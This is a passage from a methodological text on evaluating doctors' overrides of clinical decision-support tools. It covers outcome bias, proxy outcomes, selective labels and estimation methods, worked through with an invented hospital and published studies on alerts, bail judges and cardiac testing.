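Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied primary-care practices in Boston where staff had already removed many unhelpful drug-interaction alerts. They sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. Average prescribers might do better than these heavy overriders. The reviewers judged each override mainly by the pair of drugs involved. They considered an override inappropriate if the combination carried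 a serious risk, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, whether or not the patient was harmed.

In a Seoul emergency department, the main problem was the alerts rather than the doctors' responses to them. For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts about 20 medications for which doctors often overrode alerts. They judged only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant and the doctor's response appropriate in 353 cases (92.4%).

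These counts also show that an acceptance can be more informative than an override. Doctors overrode 355 alerts, of which 15 (4%) were relevant, and accepted 21, of which 13 (62%) were relevant. An override lowered the chance that an alert was relevant from about 7% to 4%, while an acceptance raised it to 62%, though that last figure comes from only 21 cases. In the invented hospital, doctors usually accept, so their overrides change the estimate more than their acceptances do.

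### What a reviewer's verdict can replace

Reviewers can judge an override by what the doctor could have known at the time, without waiting to see what happens to the patient. They can also notice when the doctor overlooked something in the chart. Some evidence suggests that their verdicts are related to harm. Poly and colleagues report that, in intensive care, there were 16.5 potential or definite drug injuries per 100 overrides that reviewers had called inappropriate, compared with 2.74 per 100 that they had called appropriate. This suggests that reviewers can tell riskier overrides from safer ones. But because the doctors overrode the alert in every case, the comparison can't show how the same patients would have fared if their doctors had accepted it.

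Reviewers also can't do much to assess private information, because they work from the chart. If the doctor at the invented hospital learned about blood thinners by asking the patient and never wrote it down, a reviewer would see only what the tool saw and might well call the admission unjustified. The reviewer would then side with the tool in the cases where the doctor knew more. A similar problem arises if the alert and the reviewer's criteria come from the same guideline, because any mistake in the guideline will make a correct override look wrong.

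Agreement between reviewers doesn't remove these doubts. Researchers often measure it with kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they agree perfectly. Poly and colleagues found values from 0.79 to 0.97, but reviewers who apply the same written criteria to the same chart ought to agree. In Seoul the kappa for doctors' responses was only 0.28, but kappa can be this low even when reviewers usually agree. If two reviewers each approve 92% of responses, they would agree on about 85% by chance, and a kappa of 0.28 would mean they agreed on roughly 90%. They would still have disagreed about many of the few responses that either of them thought wrong.

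### What to record

A hospital can't recover most of this afterwards, so it has to record the information when the doctor decides. Here is what an entry might contain for one of the invented hospital's 200 overrides.

| Field | Invented entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| What the system saw | Tool version, test results up to 14:05, risk 4%, cut-off 4.8% | Whether the doctor had newer facts or a different cut-off |
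| What the doctor saw | The chart, an examination, a conversation with the patient | Whether the doctor had private information |
| The doctor's view before the advice | Admit, risk about 10% | Whether the advice changed the doctor's mind |
| Response and action taken | Rejected, admitted to a ward | What the doctor preferred |
| Stated reason | Takes blood thinners, not in the record | The likely cause |
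| Who decided, and in what conditions | Senior doctor, end of a night shift, two beds free | The effects of skill, fatigue, payment and scarcity |
| Later outcome | No serious event within 30 days | How the patient fared in a bed, though not how they would have fared at home |

Doctors must record their own view before they see the advice, because afterwards nobody can tell how much it influenced them. They then need to be able to accept, modify or reject the advice, because a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug at half the dose largely agrees with the system and has also shown which way to adjust its recommendation. For a rejection, Singh and colleagues want the log to include what the clinician did instead. They also warn that even ten seconds of form-filling is too much when a system makes dozens of recommendations an hour, so most of these entries would have to be automatic or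 take a click or two.

The log should also track each case for a while after the first response to an alert. In Seoul, the log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden, but in many of these cases the doctor had withdrawn the order after the alert and placed it again within 48 hours. Park and colleagues counted these cases as overrides, and their totals imply that there were about 155 of them among the 182.

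The stated reason is the least reliable entry in an override record. In the practices Slight and colleagues studied, prescribers had to choose a reason from a menu before continuing, and the most common choice was "will monitor as recommended." Among the approved overrides with that reason, charts showed monitoring in only 43 of 121 cases (35.5%). Some prescribers may have forgotten to order the test, and others may have picked any acceptable answer to clear the screen. Of the 98 who chose "other," 80 typed no explanation. The claim that a patient had already tolerated the combination was confirmed more often, in 63 of 78 cases.

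A doctor usually gives a reason after making the decision, for a record that a manager or a court may later read. Even if the doctor isn't lying, that reason may be the one that is easiest to defend rather than the one that led to the decision. The neonatal nurses Kahneman and Klein discuss recognised infections from cues they couldn't at first describe, and a compulsory menu of reasons would have made them pick one anyway. A log should therefore let people answer "I can't say exactly why," and the hospital should judge those overrides by their outcomes.

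## Choosing the outcome by which decisions are judged

A decision can end well or badly whether or not it was a good one, so outcomes are imperfect evidence about overrides. We assumed earlier that 16 (8%) of the invented hospital's 200 admitted patients would have had a serious event at home. A manager who reviewed the 200 admissions one at a time would call the other 184 needless.

### When a mostly needless practice pays

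The practice may still be a good one. Assume, as before, that admission prevents the event. Let H be the harm an event does and c the cost of one admission, including the bed, the staff and the patient's time. The 200 admissions cost 200c and prevent 16H of harm, so they are worthwhile if

200c < 16H, or c < 0.08H

The practice is worthwhile whenever the burden of an admission is less than 8% of the harm it would prevent in an endangered patient. The hospital counts a missed event as 20 times as bad as a needless admission, and admitting an endangered patient also carries the burden c, so H equals 21c. Preventing 16 events therefore offsets the burden of 336 admissions, and the practice required only 200.

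The same calculation supports the discharges. Admitting the other 800 patients would have cost 800c and prevented 24 events, worth 504c in total. Sending them home was the right policy even though 24 of them came to harm, unless the doctors could have noticed something that set those 24 apart.

One patient's result is also weak evidence of a doctor's skill. Suppose a skilled doctor's overrides pick out patients with an 8% risk, while another doctor admits patients at random from those the tool would send home, whose average risk is 4%. If each overrides ten times, the skilled doctor has a 43% chance of picking no endangered patients, and the random one has a 66% chance. Over 200 overrides, the skilled doctor would pick 16 on average and the random one 8, and the random one would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 16. Outcomes are therefore a far better guide to a class of similar decisions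 than to a single decision.

### How results colour judgement

People judge single decisions by their results. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a doctor decided to go ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, though 8% of patients died from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

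Across seven matched pairs of cases, the gap between the students' ratings of the two versions averaged 0.70. The students knew everything the doctor knew, so the outcome should not have affected their ratings. The gap may have been smaller than usual because each student rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. When Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, although those seven had also shown the bias.

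The bias also extends to outcomes that never happened. In another experiment, 40 people rated decisions about gambles on a scale from 30 to −30. A man's decision to take a sure $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. So even a hospital that could see every counterfactual outcome would be prone to outcome bias.

In the last experiment, students read about a classmate who chose between two decks of cards, with a prize for drawing red. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching made sense after a black card but not after a red one, because a red card was evidence that the unknown deck had more red cards than black. Even so, when the classmate switched after a red card and won again, 13 students became more willing to let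 the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. When the classmate switched after a black card and lost again, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Only 44 participants said that the outcome shouldn't count, and they also showed the bias, with averages of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death.

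Medical training doesn't remove the bias. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024), Plaum, Visser and colleagues asked 191 Dutch emergency doctors and general practitioners to rate the care in four written cases. In a case of abdominal pain, 88% of those told that the patient did well called the care adequate, compared with 84% of those told no outcome and 44% of those told that the patient did badly. Those told of the bad outcome also put its probability at 32%, compared with 15% among those told no outcome. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after it has happened. In a chest-pain case with poor care, a good outcome raised approval from 8% to 24%. The outcome made no difference in the one case where the care was excellent, and years of experience didn't affect the ratings in any of the four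 cases.

### What this does to reviews of overrides

If reviewers know what happened to each patient, their judgments of overrides will partly reflect luck, and that luck will affect what a tool trained on those judgments learns. A hospital that also uses the outcomes as evidence would count them twice, once directly and once through the reviewers' judgments.

Harm also affects which cases are reviewed. Plaum and colleagues think hospitals are likely to investigate cases with poor outcomes more often, even when the care was no different. At the invented hospital, the 24 patients who came to harm at home would probably all be reviewed, and each would look like a case where the doctor should have overridden the tool. Nobody would review the case of a patient who spent an uneventful night on a ward. Such reviews would push both the doctors and the tool towards admitting more people, although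 admitting all 800 would cost more than it saved.

The hospital can avoid much of this by choosing cases for review at random and hiding what happened next.

There is one good reason to let a single outcome count. Baron and Hershey point out that when a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, the outcome is indirect evidence of it. If a doctor admits a patient who "looked wrong" and the patient collapses an hour later, the doctor probably did see something. Doctors often have information the reviewer lacks, so this will often apply to overrides. But the hospital should add that evidence separately, after the reviewer has judged the decision without knowing the outcome.

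### When the measured outcome is a poor stand-in

Judging whole classes of decisions reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if the hospital has measured the wrong outcome. A *proxy* is a measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that many American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost.

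The algorithm predicted cost well. Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs, for example $5,147 and $4,995 a year at the median score. But at the threshold for automatic selection, the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible causes, including poorer access to care and distrust of doctors. They estimate that removing the gap in health at each score would raise the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

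Doctors made many of the final decisions about who joined the programme, so the researchers could compare the patients who enrolled with those who would have been chosen under other rules. Each row of this table covers the same number of patients, 1.3% of the sample.

| How patients were chosen | Black patients | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
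| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The doctors did badly when judged by cost. Their patients accounted for less spending than patients drawn at random at the same scores, and for less than a third of the spending of those the cost rule would have selected. The doctors did about as well as the random draw when judged by illness, and the cost rule's lead over them was much smaller on that measure. Some of the shortfall may not have been due to the doctors, since enrolment also depended on administrative conditions such as living outside a nursing home.

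The table also shows that a seemingly objective outcome can be more biased than the people it is supposed to correct. If the predicted number of chronic conditions is the fairer standard, the doctors enrolled too few Black patients, but the cost rule would have enrolled even fewer. A health system that treated spending as the correct standard and retrained its doctors to match it would have worsened the disparity while its accuracy figures improved.

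An override is a proxy too. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Inversion Problem* that an algorithm trained on a radiologist's diagnoses predicts what the radiologist decides in the moment, although its makers wanted it to predict the radiologist's considered judgement. A hospital could narrow that gap by asking doctors to review some of their own overrides the next day, before they learn how the patients fared.

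### Aims that nobody measured

A measured outcome can be accurate but leave out a cost or benefit of the decision, called an *omitted payoff*. People who take omitted payoffs into account can look mistaken when they are not.

A decision may do good that no one records. On the child-abuse hotline, a call worker can send a social worker to visit a family, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the visit may reduce the danger to the child. If the visit makes the child safe, the authorities have no reason to remove the child from the home. But the deployed model predicts removal, so the visit would count as a false alarm.

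In other cases, the decision has an aim that the chosen outcome doesn't measure. Suppose a doctor at the invented hospital admits a patient whose risk of a serious event is only 2%, because the patient has no safe place to sleep. With H at 21c, the admission prevents an average of 0.42c of medical harm and costs c, so it is a mistake on the measured outcome. It was still the right decision if a safe night was worth more than 0.58c, or 58% of the cost of an admission. The hospital has no figure for the value of a safe night, but its staff can judge whether 58% is plausible. The justification would be much weaker if the unmeasured benefit had to be worth the cost of fifty admissions.

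Some unmeasured aims should not count in a decision's favor. Singh and colleagues define the true value of a treatment partly by the clinic's payment contract, which makes sense for predicting what doctors will do. But a hospital that used the same definition to decide who was right could count a referral as correct because it earned a fee. Singh and colleagues therefore want training data from clinics whose pay depends on patients' health.

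### Trying several outcomes

The most practical check is to repeat the comparison with different outcomes and see whether the result holds. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared bail judges with an algorithm that predicts what defendants would do if released. In one simulation, the algorithm's choices reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Every category of crime fell in the simulations, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while racial disparities also shrank. Preventing violent crime and treating racial groups more equally therefore don't seem to justify the judges' decisions. The judges could still have been pursuing something that the data didn't cover, such as keeping a parent at home. A separate problem is that the comparison had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released,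 because the judges' decisions prevented those outcomes from being observed.

Obermeyer and colleagues tried several outcomes too. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol, so the finding didn't depend on how anyone counted chronic conditions. The researchers also trained three new algorithms on the same patients, one to predict total cost, one to predict avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and one to predict active chronic conditions. All three predicted one another's outcomes reasonably well, so overall accuracy would not have revealed how much they differed in the Black share of the highest-risk group, which was 14.1% when predicting total cost, 21.0% for avoidable cost and 26.7% for chronic conditions. When the original algorithm's manufacturer tried predicting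 a mixture of health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

A hospital that tries this should choose its outcomes in advance, because with twenty to pick from, one will probably favour the doctors by chance and another the tool. It also needs outcomes with different weaknesses. If it learns of deaths, return visits and new diagnoses only when patients come back to it, all three outcomes will miss the same patients.

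### Late, missing and unevenly recorded outcomes

Many outcomes take weeks or months to measure. Singh and colleagues give the examples of blood pressure after 30 days and hospital admission within 90. A tool that updates every month will have incomplete results for its most recent overrides, and it should treat the missing outcomes as unknown. Counting them as "no event" would make every recent discharge look safe. Waiting longer catches more events, but more of them will be unrelated to the original decision.

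Uneven recording can do more damage than data missing evenly across all patients. Suppose two groups of patients at the invented hospital both have an 8% risk of an event if sent home. The hospital records every event in the first group but only half of those in the second, because many of those patients go to a different hospital when they fall ill. The second group's recorded risk is therefore 4%. With a cut-off of 4.8%, admission looks worthwhile only for the first group. Doctors who admit patients from the second group will seem overcautious, and a tool trained on these records will recommend sending those patients home.

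Courts face a similar difficulty. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that measured crime partly reflects how closely the police watch a group. A judge who releases defendants from a heavily policed neighbourhood may therefore appear to make more mistakes than another judge whose defendants behave the same way but are policed less.

### When people disagree about the aim

Even complete and accurate outcome data can't settle every dispute. Two people may agree on how many children a policy of home visits would protect and how many families it would needlessly disturb, and still disagree about whether to adopt it.

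It is worth checking whether such a disagreement affects the verdict. The invented hospital's 200 overrides prevented 16 events and caused 184 needless admissions, so overriding was worthwhile for anyone who thinks a missed event is more than 11.5 times as bad as a needless admission. Of the 800 discharged patients, 776 were fine and 24 were not, so sending them home was right for anyone who puts that ratio below about 32. The hospital, which says 20, and the doctor who says 30 can therefore both approve of what the doctors did overall. Someone who says 40 would have admitted all 1,000 patients, and someone who says 10 would have sent them all home. Better records wouldn't change either person's mind, because the two already agree about what would happen to the patients.

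## Estimating outcomes that the decision prevented anyone from seeing

The people in that dispute could agree on what would happen to the patients only because the invented example specified that 16 of the 200 admitted patients would have had a serious event at home. The hospital's records show only the 24 events among the 800 patients who went home.

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. A label is the recorded outcome that a system learns to predict, and labels are selective when they exist only for cases that received a particular decision. A court finds out whether a defendant will turn up for trial only if a judge releases them, and a bank finds out whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan.

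If the doctors had picked the 200 at random, the missing outcomes would hardly matter, because the other 800 would be a fair sample of all the patients. But a doctor who learns that a patient takes blood thinners is more likely to admit them, and the drug also makes a serious event more likely. *Unobserved confounding* occurs when something missing from the records, such as the drug here, affects both the decision and the outcome.

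### What a tool learns from the 800

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on selective labels estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), where Y is the outcome, X is the person's record, and D = 1 means that someone made the decision that reveals the outcome. Its users want P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome for anyone with that record. At the hospital, the model estimates the risk at home only for patients whom a doctor had already judged safe to send home.

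Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients have records showing that they recently fainted, and that 12 of them would have an event if sent home. The doctors examine these 100 patients closely and admit 50, including 10 of the 12. Only 2 of the 50 who go home have an event, which is 4%. A tool retrained on the 800 would therefore estimate the risk for patients who have fainted at 4%, below the hospital's 4.8% cut-off, and would keep advising discharge. The true risk is 12%, and the tool would underestimate it even more if the doctors were better at identifying the patients in danger.

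Testing the tool on more records of the same kind wouldn't expose the mistake, since 4% of the fainting patients in those records do have events. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) make the general point in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that the error rate measured on labelled cases can differ from the true one, no matter how many cases there are. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova saw this happen when they altered records from a child-abuse hotline so that workers confidently and correctly screened out a large share of calls. A model trained only on the investigated calls did badly on the screened-out calls, and the failure appeared only when the researchers included those calls in the test. In the unaltered records the problem was small, because workers were seldom so sure that a call needed no investigation.

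### Bounds that assume nothing about the missing patients

The hospital can start by working out the lowest and highest possible event rates if everyone had been sent home. If none of the 200 would have had an event at home, there would have been 24 events, a rate of 2.4%. If all of them would have, there would have been 224, a rate of 22.4%.

Under these worst-case bounds, the 200 admissions could have prevented anywhere from 0 to 200 events, a range too wide to show whether the overrides were worthwhile. The hospital considers 20 admissions worthwhile if they prevent one event, so the 200 admissions had to prevent at least 10.

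A modest assumption narrows these bounds considerably. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends stating a limit on how much unseen cases can differ, on average, from seen cases with the same recorded features, then reporting the resulting range. Suppose the admitted patients were at least as risky as those sent home (3%) but no more than four times as risky (12%). Then 6 to 24 of the 200 would have had events, and the overall rate would be between 3.0% and 4.8%. The hospital can also calculate how risky the admitted patients had to be for the overrides to be worthwhile. Here, they had to be at least 1.6 times as risky as the others, and doctors who couldn't estimate the risk itself may still have a view on whether that ratio is plausible.

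Some comparisons don't depend on the missing outcomes. If a new rule kept all 200 admissions and added 50 of the patients who went home, the hospital could count how many of the 24 events it would have caught. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) extend this idea in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. They measure accuracy by the share of people an algorithm classifies wrongly, and fairness by how equally two groups receive the decision. Without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing, they can check whether an existing yes-or-no algorithm could be among the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. If it couldn't, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

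### Teams that receive similar patients by chance

The hospital can learn more if its doctors differ in how often they override. Suppose it has three teams and assigns each patient to one at random. The team in the example so far overrides the tool for 20% of the patients the tool would send home. The other two override it for 40% and 5%. Here are their results per 1,000 such patients, with the worst-case bounds for each team.

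| Override rate | Patients sent home | Events among them | Fewest events if all 1,000 had gone home | Most events if all 1,000 had gone home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 600 | 12 (2.0%) | 12 | 412 |
| 20% | 800 | 24 (3.0%) | 24 | 224 |
| 5% | 950 | about 36 (3.75%) | 36 | 86 |

Because patients were assigned to teams at random, each team's 1,000 patients would have had about the same number of events if all of them had been sent home. That number has to fit all three rows, so it lies between 36 and 86, or 3.6% and 8.6%. The middle team saw 24 of those events, which leaves between 12 and 62 among the 200 patients it admitted. Even 12 is more than the 10 needed to justify the admissions. The hospital has therefore shown that these overrides were worthwhile as a group, without knowing how any one of the 200 would have done at home.

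This works only if the rates come from many thousands of patients. With 1,000 per team, a gap between 24 and 36 events could easily be luck.

To get a single figure instead of a range, the hospital has to guess the event rate for a team that never overrides. The event rate among patients sent home rises from 2.0% to 3.0% to 3.75% as the override rate falls from 40% to 20% to 5%. That is 0.05 percentage points for each point of the override rate, so a straight line through the three teams' results reaches 4.0% at zero overrides, or 40 events per 1,000 patients. The middle team saw 24 events among the 800 patients it sent home, so the other 16 would have been among the 200 it admitted.

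*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses this kind of extrapolation for New York bail judges. The method starts with a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If courts assign defendants to judges at random, the misconduct rate among the people this judge released would be close to the average for all defendants. No such judge exists, so the paper extrapolates from real judges with high release rates. The method doesn't require a theory of how judges decide, or that judges agree on which defendants are riskier, but the fitted line or curve must have the right shape.

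### How the line can go wrong

The straight line implies that about 4 of the 50 patients (9%) admitted by the most sparing team were in danger. But even the most reluctant doctors wouldn't send these patients home, so the true number may be much higher. If it were 15, the total would be about 51 events, and the middle team's 200 would include 27 of them instead of 16. The three teams' results are consistent with both numbers, because the curve would bend between 5% and zero, where there is no team to observe.

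Rambachan (2022) notes in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that extrapolations about bail may depend heavily on the chosen curve when no judge comes close to releasing everyone. In the New York data that Kleinberg and colleagues used, the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, so estimating outcomes for all defendants means extending the curve from there to 100%.

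The method also fails if the teams' patients differ. Suppose the 5% team works on weekday mornings, when patients are healthier. If it had received the same mix of patients as the middle team, it would have seen events in 4.5% of those it sent home, instead of 3.75%. A line through those two teams would then reach 5.0%, which implies 26 endangered patients among the 200. The method also fails if the teams differ in other ways that affect the outcome. If the 40% team phones everyone it sends home, the calls may improve its patients' outcomes and make the line too steep.

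A hospital can partly check for such problems by comparing the recorded features of each team's patients, though no test can compare features that nobody recorded. Kleinberg and colleagues did this for judges and found that defendants' recorded characteristics were not systematically related to the judge's leniency within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2024) reviews the assumptions behind such comparisons and the tests for them.

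### An exact formula with a demanding assumption

Chen and colleagues ask when several decision-makers make it possible to recover the true risk exactly. Their formula for two teams is simple:

risk = difference in events per patient ÷ difference in the share of patients sent home

The middle team sends home 200 more patients per 1,000 than the 40% team and sees 12 more events, so the formula gives 6%. The 5% team sends home 150 more per 1,000 than the middle team and sees about 12 more events, which gives nearly 8%. The straight line through the same data, however, gave 4%.

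The formula is correct only if the extra patients are typical of everyone with the same record, meaning that any unrecorded facts that make the teams disagree about a patient are unrelated to the patient's risk. At the hospital, the teams disagree mostly about patients who look unwell, so the formula gives too high a figure. The 1,000 patients have only one average risk, so the different answers from two pairs of teams are a sign that the assumption is false.

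Chen and colleagues themselves consider this assumption too strong. When it fails, they use the tightest bounds the data allow and train a classifier to do as well as possible in the worst case within those bounds. For the invented hospital, the bounds give a range of 3.6% to 8.6%, which contains all the estimates above.

### Contraction

The hospital may not need to know the overall risk. If it only wants to know whether the tool ranks patients better than the doctors do, it can use *contraction*, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The method starts with the team that overrides least, because that team's records have the fewest missing outcomes.

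This team sent 950 of its 1,000 patients home, and the hospital knows what happened to all 950. Suppose the tool ranks them by risk, and the hospital removes the riskiest 150 from the count, as if it had admitted them. That leaves 800 patients, the same number the middle team sent home. The middle team's 800 had 24 events. If the remaining 800 here had 20, the tool's extra admissions were better chosen than the middle team's, and if they had 30, the doctors chose better.

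Kleinberg and colleagues applied this to bail in New York, where the outcome was whether a defendant failed to appear in court. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and their defendants' rate of failure to appear was 9.9% lower. If the extra detentions had followed the algorithm's ranking, the same increase would have cut failures by 20.1%, and an increase of only 2.8 points would have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction. The algorithm would have taken all the extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, whereas the judges took only a third of theirs from that group.

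Contraction avoids guessing at missing outcomes, but it can overstate the algorithm's performance. The 50 patients whom the sparing team admitted stay admitted, and the doctors may have chosen them using information the tool lacks. If that team is unusually good at this, the comparison counts its skill as the tool's. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore have to assume that, among released defendants with the same predicted risk, those released by lenient and strict judges are equally risky on average. They present evidence that the most lenient judges had no special skill in using such information.

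The method is also limited to rules that admit more people than the sparing team did. It can't evaluate one that would send home any of the 50 people that team admitted.

### Matching and weighting on recorded features

Many hospitals have no comparable teams, but they can still use matching. They compare each admitted patient with patients who have the same record and went home, and assume that all of them face the same risk.

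In the fainting example, 4% of the fainting patients who went home had an event, so matching predicts 2 events among the 50 who were admitted. The other 900 patients include 750 who went home, of whom 22 (2.9%) had an event, so matching predicts 4.4 events among the 150 who were admitted. The predicted total is about 6, but the example has 16. Six events are too few to justify 200 admissions, so matching makes the overrides look like a mistake.

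Weighting gives the same answer. Half of the fainting patients went home, so each one who did counts twice, and each of the other patients sent home counts 1.2 times. The 24 recorded events then represent 30.4 events among all 1,000 patients, about 6 more than actually happened.

Both methods assume that, among patients with the same record, the doctors' choices were unrelated to risk. This rules out doctors having private information about risk, so a hospital can't use either method to find out whether its doctors have any. The more information doctors have that the tool lacks, the more these methods will understate the value of their overrides.

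The methods also need some patients of every kind to have gone home. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. If nobody like them is ever released, the methods have no comparable defendants to match them with or to give extra weight. In such cases the researchers would fall back on the experts' shared decision, even though the experts may all be making the same mistake.

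Liu and colleagues show that when both conditions hold, the data determine exactly the whole set of best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, for any way of measuring them. Kleinberg and colleagues also relied on this approach to get the 24.7% reduction in crime mentioned earlier, assigning jailed defendants the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. They report broadly similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see that the algorithm could not.

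### Following the system at random

The most direct way to learn what would have happened is to follow the system's advice in a random sample of disputes. Because the choice is random, the doctor's private information can't affect which of those patients go home, and the hospital doesn't have to assume anything about the shape of a line or about what the records leave out.

The hospital can't do this with the 200, because sending home a patient whom a doctor believes to be in danger, to improve software, would be indefensible. It would also take a lot of patients. If the hospital sent home 200 such patients at random and 16 had events, its estimate would be 8%, give or take about 4 percentage points, so it still couldn't be sure that the true risk was above its 4.8% cut-off.

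The method is better suited to disputes where little is at stake, such as whether to telephone a patient on Monday or Wednesday, or whether to show an alert about a mild drug interaction. Even then, a hospital would need ethical approval, and it should let doctors withdraw any case that worries them, but only before the draw. If doctors can reverse the result afterwards, they will do so for the patients they think are at risk, and the missing outcomes will again be the ones that matter most. The results apply only to disputes that entered the draw, not to those that doctors withdrew.

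In some fields even a small trial is out of the question. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. The doctors' forecast, which a model is supposed to improve, therefore hides the outcome, and it may depend on things they noticed at the bedside and never wrote down. According to the paper, the assumptions needed to estimate the missing outcomes are hard to justify in this setting. Its title suggests the alternative of asking experts what they think would have happened. Their answers add information but are still judgements, not ground truth.

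### Heart attacks that doctors did and didn't test for

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) combined several of these ideas to separate doctors' errors from their superior knowledge. It examined 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors decided whom to test for a blocked coronary artery, using either a stress test or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries. They tested only 2.9% of patients, so nobody knows what the tests would have found in the rest.

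The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, and used it only to find groups of patients where the doctors might have made mistakes. They then looked at what had happened to those patients, rather than assuming the model was right when it disagreed with the doctors. For tested patients, they used the *yield*, the share who went on to have a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery. For untested patients, they used heart problems and deaths in the following 30 days.

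The average yield was 14.6%, but it ranged from 1% in the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk to 55% in the tenth with the highest. Testing looked reasonable on average, at $89,714 per year of life saved. But in the lowest-risk fifth it cost $1,352,466 per year of life saved, and 62% of all tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. The doctors may have known things about the low-risk patients that the model didn't, but the tests still rarely found anything to treat.

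The untested patients were harder to judge. Doctors had tested only 38.3% of the patients in the model's highest-risk group. If the model's predictions were right, testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had passed over would find 2,738 more blockages, in a sample where doctors had found 266. Mullainathan and Obermeyer thought this implausible and suspected unobserved confounding. They checked using electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that had been available to the doctors but not included in the model. Adding the ECGs, for patients who had them, lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of patients and for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. So the doctors did have useful information that the model lacked, and predicting the missing test results from the records alone would have exaggerated the doctors' mistakes.

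If that information had fully justified their decisions not to test, few untested patients should have come to harm. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of a serious cardiac event within 30 days is 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients, but 15.6% in the highest-risk group, which contained 0.15% of them, and 6.8% in the next group.

The doctors might still have recognised the danger but decided that these patients were too frail for treatment. If so, they would at least have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and helps to guide other care. So the researchers removed everyone who had received one. Among the remaining high-risk patients, whom the doctors apparently never suspected of having a heart problem, 4.3% had an event. When the researchers instead removed everyone who had received a blood test for heart damage, the figure was 6.6%.

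The last piece of evidence came from chance differences between shifts of triage staff. Some shifts led to more testing than others, and patients couldn't choose their shift. More testing made no detectable difference to patients' health on average. But for the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, the death rate over the next year was about a third lower on the shifts with the most testing than on those with the least.

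Earning money from tests might lead doctors to test too many people, but it wouldn't make them miss the people who need a test most. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore conclude that the doctors were misjudging risk. They are much less certain how many untested patients should have been tested. Depending on the assumptions, their estimate ranges from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number doctors did test. Comparing shifts also provides no information about patients whom no shift would have tested.

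The invented hospital could use part of this method. It already has records of what later happened to the patients it sent home. For the 200 it admitted, it could count how many received treatment available only in hospital. If some recognisable group of them almost never did, those admissions were probably unnecessary, unless being on the ward prevented the problem that would have needed treatment. This is a bigger worry for admissions than for heart tests, because a test protects a patient only by leading to treatment.

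### When no private information could explain the choices

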